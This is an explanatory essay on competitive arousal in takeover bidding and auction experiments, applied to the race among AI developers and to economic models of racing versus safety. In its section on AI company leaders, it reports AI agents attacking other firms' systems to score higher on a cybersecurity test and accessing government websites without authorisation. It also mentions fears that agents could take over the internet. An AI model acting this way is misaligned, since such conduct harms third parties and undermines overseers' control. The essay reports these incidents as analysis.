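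Boston Scientific may also have had a good strategic reason to pay more than Johnson & Johnson. Garber (2006), in *The price of growth in the medical-device industry*, points out that Boston Scientific depended heavily on one product, drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, and that Guidant gave it a second business. He thought it plausible that both companies had acted in their own best interests, although he was writing before the worst of the losses. Buying Guidant also kept its promising stent from Johnson & Johnson, but the benefit was limited because Boston Scientific had to sell Guidant's stent business to Abbott, which then became a strong competitor.

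The 2008 article allows for such motives. According to the summary in CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything*, a company may include in its maximum price a premium for eliminating a competitor. This is reasonable advice, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a company that pays more than the target alone is worth has not necessarily lost control. To show that Boston Scientific did, one would need evidence that it set a maximum beforehand, including any such premium, and then exceeded it.

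A single famous failure like Guidant is weak evidence. Lee and Malmendier cite a study of contested mergers by Malmendier and Moretti, in which the winners on average performed worse than the losers afterwards. This suggests Guidant was not an isolated case, but arousal and the winner's curse would both produce that pattern.

### Advice for each cause

The 2008 article recommends avoiding head-to-head contests where possible and otherwise weakening the three causes of arousal. To reduce rivalry, it says, executives should remember that competitors are ordinary parties with their own interests. If that fails, they should hand the negotiation to someone less emotionally invested, who can also question whether the deal is worth doing. To reduce time pressure, they should ask whether they must decide today, and extend or drop arbitrary deadlines. CBS News gives the example of an executive who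 negotiated important deals only over breakfast, because he was sharpest then, but gave up the rule after repeatedly agreeing to price concessions he regretted. To reduce the effect of an audience, companies should share responsibility among several people, so that attention doesn't fall on one person, and set their walk-away price before news of the bid gets out.

Graf, König and colleagues (2012), in *Debiasing competitive irrationality*, tested some similar measures in online experiments with 934 managers. They studied the tendency to sacrifice profit merely to do better than a competitor. They found support for two of five countermeasures: reducing time pressure and training managers to recognise the bias. Contrary to their expectations, making managers feel accountable could worsen decisions. This fits the article's warning about being in the spotlight, and it suggests that scrutiny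 from boards may not keep executives level-headed.

The training consisted of reading quotations from the 2008 article. Hafenbrädl and Woike report that this training, the strongest of the five measures, reduced the share of managers choosing the less profitable option from 31 to 23 per cent, a difference that was only marginally statistically significant. The managers were also making a single choice on a web page, a very different situation from a bidding war.

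### Limits and experience

Hafenbrädl and Woike looked for a stronger remedy and tested several ways of preparing people for a dollar auction, with 1,229 participants in total. They began with students and the same 10-franc dollar auction as before. Twenty-eight students first imagined how the auction might go and chose a maximum bid. The limit stayed on the screen, turned red when the student exceeded it and came with a warning, but it was not binding. Eleven of the 28 exceeded their limits. The top bid passed 10 francs in five of seven groups, compared with six of seven without limits, and in one group it reached 111 francs.

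Experience worked better as a remedy. When students played a second dollar auction right after their first, bidding passed 10 francs in only one of seven groups. The same happened in groups that had not played but had read how much earlier groups lost. Executives in an MBA course escalated about as much as students in their first auction, losing 5.07 francs on average, but lost 1.18 in their second.

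With only seven groups per condition, these results could have been due to chance, so Hafenbrädl and Woike repeated the test online with 1,001 Americans. Each participant knowingly bid for 50 cents against a computer that imitated earlier players.

| Preparation | Average highest bid in cents |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2 |
| Setting a limit | 43.0 |
| Reading how earlier players had fared | 34.0 |
| Playing an ordinary ascending auction first | 54.4 |

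Of those who set a limit, 61 per cent exceeded it. The sample was large enough to be reasonably confident that limits did not lower bids by five cents or more. Practice in an ordinary auction did not help and seems to have done harm. Practice in a dollar auction helped, even in a different game in which staying in cost both players five cents every five seconds. People who had already played a dollar auction spent an average of 43.5 cents before leaving that game, while newcomers spent 60.7.

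Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the failure of limits to a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people can't imagine how they will feel once aroused, so the limits they set seem irrelevant during the bidding. Some participants described this, and one wanted "to inflict financial damage" on the computer. People who reported more excitement and enthusiasm also bid more, but they reported these feelings after the auction, and no one took physiological measurements.

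A less emotional explanation is the dollar auction's payment rule, which tempts even calm bidders to exceed their limit if they did not foresee the trap. In a separate experiment, Hafenbrädl and Woike asked people to imagine having bid 48 cents against another player's 50, and this did not help either. Figures on earlier players' losses suggest whether an opponent will give up, which people cannot learn by imagining that moment. The figures could therefore have lowered bids by correcting bidders' expectations about their opponents, without calming anybody.

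For the same reason, the experiments are only a partial test of the advice to fix a walk-away price. In an ordinary auction, a bidder who stops at the limit pays nothing. A takeover falls between an ordinary auction and the experiments, because a losing company still pays its lawyers and bankers but not the purchase price. IESE's *How Not to Lose Your Head in a Bidding War* (2018), a summary from Hafenbrädl's business school, also recommends setting a limit, and advises managers who have never been through an escalating contest to consult people who have.

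Bidders in these experiments had also set their limits privately and could break them with a click. Johnson & Johnson's managers had to defend theirs to a board of directors, with years of profit projections available. Lee and Malmendier point out that an eBay user can get some of the same protection by checking the fixed price, entering a single maximum bid and ignoring messages that someone has bid higher.

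## The comparison with the race among AI developers

Companies and states are competing to build the most capable AI first, under all three conditions in the 2005 model: rivalry, time pressure and an audience. If competitive arousal can make executives pay too much for a pacemaker company, it might also make them train or release AI systems sooner than they would on calm reflection. But they may also have ordinary reasons to hurry, and economists have built several models in which companies race without any competitive arousal.

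### Rivals, deadlines and onlookers

Only a few companies lead the field, and their heads know one another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to work with Sam Altman at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to NYU Stern's *Rivalry Increases Risk-taking and Physiological Stress*, rivalry is more likely when competitors are few and evenly matched. The research it summarises also links rivalry to risk-taking, which matters more in the AI race than the size of a bid. In professional American football, teams facing a rival were 37 per cent more likely to attempt a two-point conversion than the safer one-point kick. Students in an experiment took 17 per cent more risks against perceived rivals, and a greater rise in heart rate explained part of the difference. Neither result shows bad judgement, since a team that takes more risks may also win more.

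The companies are under time pressure because they are so close to one another. Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that executives fear losing the lead if they show restraint. Unlike an auction, this contest has no set end. Each release starts another round, so the pressure is probably steadier than in the last minute of an auction.

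The onlookers include investors, governments and the press. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Governments may instead push companies to slow down. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI held back a new model for safety reasons in September 2026, AI executives were due at the White House the next day. In the 2005 model, an audience increases arousal and so raises bids, but some of this audience wanted the companies to slow down.

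No published study appears to have tested for competitive arousal in AI developers, or even proposed the comparison. The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people who played an "AI race" game in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

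Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's choices mattered more. In an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

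Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as a fear of falling behind, which sounds like arousal, but they did not measure arousal. The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks even if they were calm. Unsafe moves were the fastest way to catch up, and only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who took risks and still lost was no worse off for having taken them.

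### Racing without excitement

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows how calm self-interest can lead people to risk a catastrophe. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and so more likely to win a contest for a prize, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. The most reckless player's choice determines the risk for everyone. Winning is worth v, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every player. A player's expected payoff is therefore (1 − r)pv − r, where r is the probability of a catastrophe and p is the player's chance of winning if there isn't one.

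In this model, a player who is more careful than the most reckless player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, even if some care much less about the prize than others.

Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion as players loosen their restrictions. With N players, the lowest probability of catastrophe that self-interest can sustain is

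r = av(N − 1) / [av(N − 1) + N(N + v)]

where a measures how decisive a technological advantage is. If one of two players has technology that is 10 per cent stronger, that player wins 57 per cent of the time when a is 3 and 95 per cent of the time when a is 30. The table applies the formula to a prize worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost.

| Number of players | Risk of catastrophe, a = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, a = 30 |
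|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would have no reason to take a risk, because it would win anyway. If a small lead nearly decided the contest, two calm developers would accept a 42 per cent chance of a disaster ten times as bad as the prize is good. To an outside observer, their behaviour would look much like a frenzy. These are the best of the stable outcomes, since it is also always stable for every developer to be completely reckless.

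*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a different choice, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firm that gets there first gains, but a catastrophe would harm every firm. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off on balance if AGI arrives. Staying out would not protect them from the catastrophe, so, as Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

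*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that each choose whether to launch a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it first. Launching before the rival brings a larger share of the market, but an unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Both firms may launch early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes a firm launches early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a "FOMO-driven" race, after the fear of missing out. The firms in the model act on calculation, not emotion. They can also wait too long, each hoping that the other's launch will reveal whether the technology is safe.

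All these results depend on assumptions about what racing is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes those assumptions, arguing that racing isn't in a developer's own interest because it sacrifices safety, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, companies that race are making a mistake that incentives alone can't explain. Arousal could explain it, but so could a calm overestimate of the prize, like that of the stock analysts who approved of the Guidant deal.

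### Two competitors or many

The number of competitors does not fully separate these explanations. Competitive arousal should be strongest between two rivals, and Polborn also finds that two is the worst number, as long as nobody values the prize more than they fear the catastrophe. With more rivals, loosening the restrictions a little is less likely to decide who wins, while the catastrophe remains just as bad for the player who causes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict instead that more firms make the race riskier. Choi and colleagues consider only two firms, so they make no prediction about larger numbers.

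Polborn helped to write both models, which conflict because their assumptions differ. In his own model, imposing or removing restrictions takes no resources, so nobody has to choose between spending on speed and spending on safety. In the joint model that choice is central, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the choice towards speed.

If mergers reduced five leading AI companies to two and the survivors then took more risks, this would count against the joint model. It could not show whether the survivors were aroused or were calculating as Polborn's players do. To tell those apart, researchers would need something that changes how competitive people feel without changing what they stand to gain. Personal history might do this. If a company hurries more when an old adversary is three months ahead than when an equally dangerous competitor it has no history with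 is, incentives can't easily explain the difference.

Openness between companies could provide another test. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If each firm can hide its progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Calm companies should find it easier to slow down if they can see each other's progress, but aroused ones might speed up, just as bidders in Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc's experiments wanted to win more when they saw a rival respond quickly.

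### What AI company leaders have said and done

Leaders' public statements about speed mostly sound like calculation. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for global cooperation as superhuman AI came closer, and hoped that everybody would "come together" in time. A calm competitor who could not safely slow down alone would want the same. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", for reasons such as scientific discovery and national security. The statement does not suggest a wish to beat a particular rival, even if a reader doubts those reasons.

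The clearest emotion on record in the race among AI developers was a reason to stop. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in July that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

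In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Beaumont reports that the pause came after the company disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said.

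Anthropic acted without such an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as intended, and its security against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing the frontier, partly to alignment projects.

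Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for a while with rivals close behind, so their leaders cannot have been too caught up in the contest to stop. But Anthropic announced a delay of only about six weeks, OpenAI planned to resume training once it had more safeguards, and neither left the race. Their leaders could still have been affected by competitive arousal, since an excited bidder might also sit out a round.

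A calm account would predict the pauses if leaders had come to see the risks as greater. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. It also called for limits on the whole industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect such a call even from a self-interested company, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

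Amodei still thinks it undesirable to stop AI development altogether, and this view too can come from calculation. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, supposes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Leaving the race would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But the argument holds only if Anthropic's leaders are right that they are the safer developers, and people who badly want to win may find that easy to believe. Competitive feeling could therefore affect the decision by biasing an estimate that the leaders sincerely hold.

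Published statements are weak evidence of how anyone felt. An executive who rushed out a model to beat a rival would be unlikely to say so, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to sound calm. Another commenter on the same post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

### How an AI company differs from a bidder

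Students in the fast Karlsruhe auctions usually dropped out after about 22 seconds. AI companies make their largest decisions over months, and many people take part. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A rush of adrenaline would fade long before such a process ended, but rivalry can last much longer, and leaders who can overrule their advisers may feel it most. Group discussion may not remove its influence, since Boston Scientific's final bid for Guidant also came out of a meeting.

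AI companies also lack the clear limit that a bidder with auction fever exceeds. A bidder can decide that a lamp is worth $100, but nobody agrees on what winning the AI race is worth. Anthropic's $30 trillion figure is for a potential market, and the company's share of it could be large or almost nothing. Whether the spending looks reckless or cheap depends on the forecast, and a company that overspends because its forecast was too optimistic has suffered something closer to the winner's curse than to auction fever.

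Safety rules that a company publishes in advance are a better equivalent of a bidder's limit. OpenAI says in its framework that it will not deploy models above a certain level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A company that dropped such a rule right after a rival's release, without learning anything new about the danger, would be acting much like a bidder who exceeds their limit. Anthropic did the reverse in November, when it decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time.

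The race also differs from an ordinary auction, where losing bidders pay nothing, because an AI company that falls behind can't recover what it spent on training. This makes the race resemble an all-pay auction, in which incentives alone can keep people raising their bids. Heavy spending by a company that is behind is therefore not a sign of arousal. The resemblance is only partial, because a company that comes second can still have paying customers.

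Someone who overbids for a lamp also bears the whole loss, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm people who had no part in the race. A company's leaders may therefore calmly take a risk that is good for the company but bad for the world. Delegating the decision to someone less invested, as the 2008 article advises, might restrain an aroused executive, but a calm one would need a different incentive, such as greater liability for harm or proof that rivals are slowing down as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for such proof in Fortune (2026), calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, partly so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
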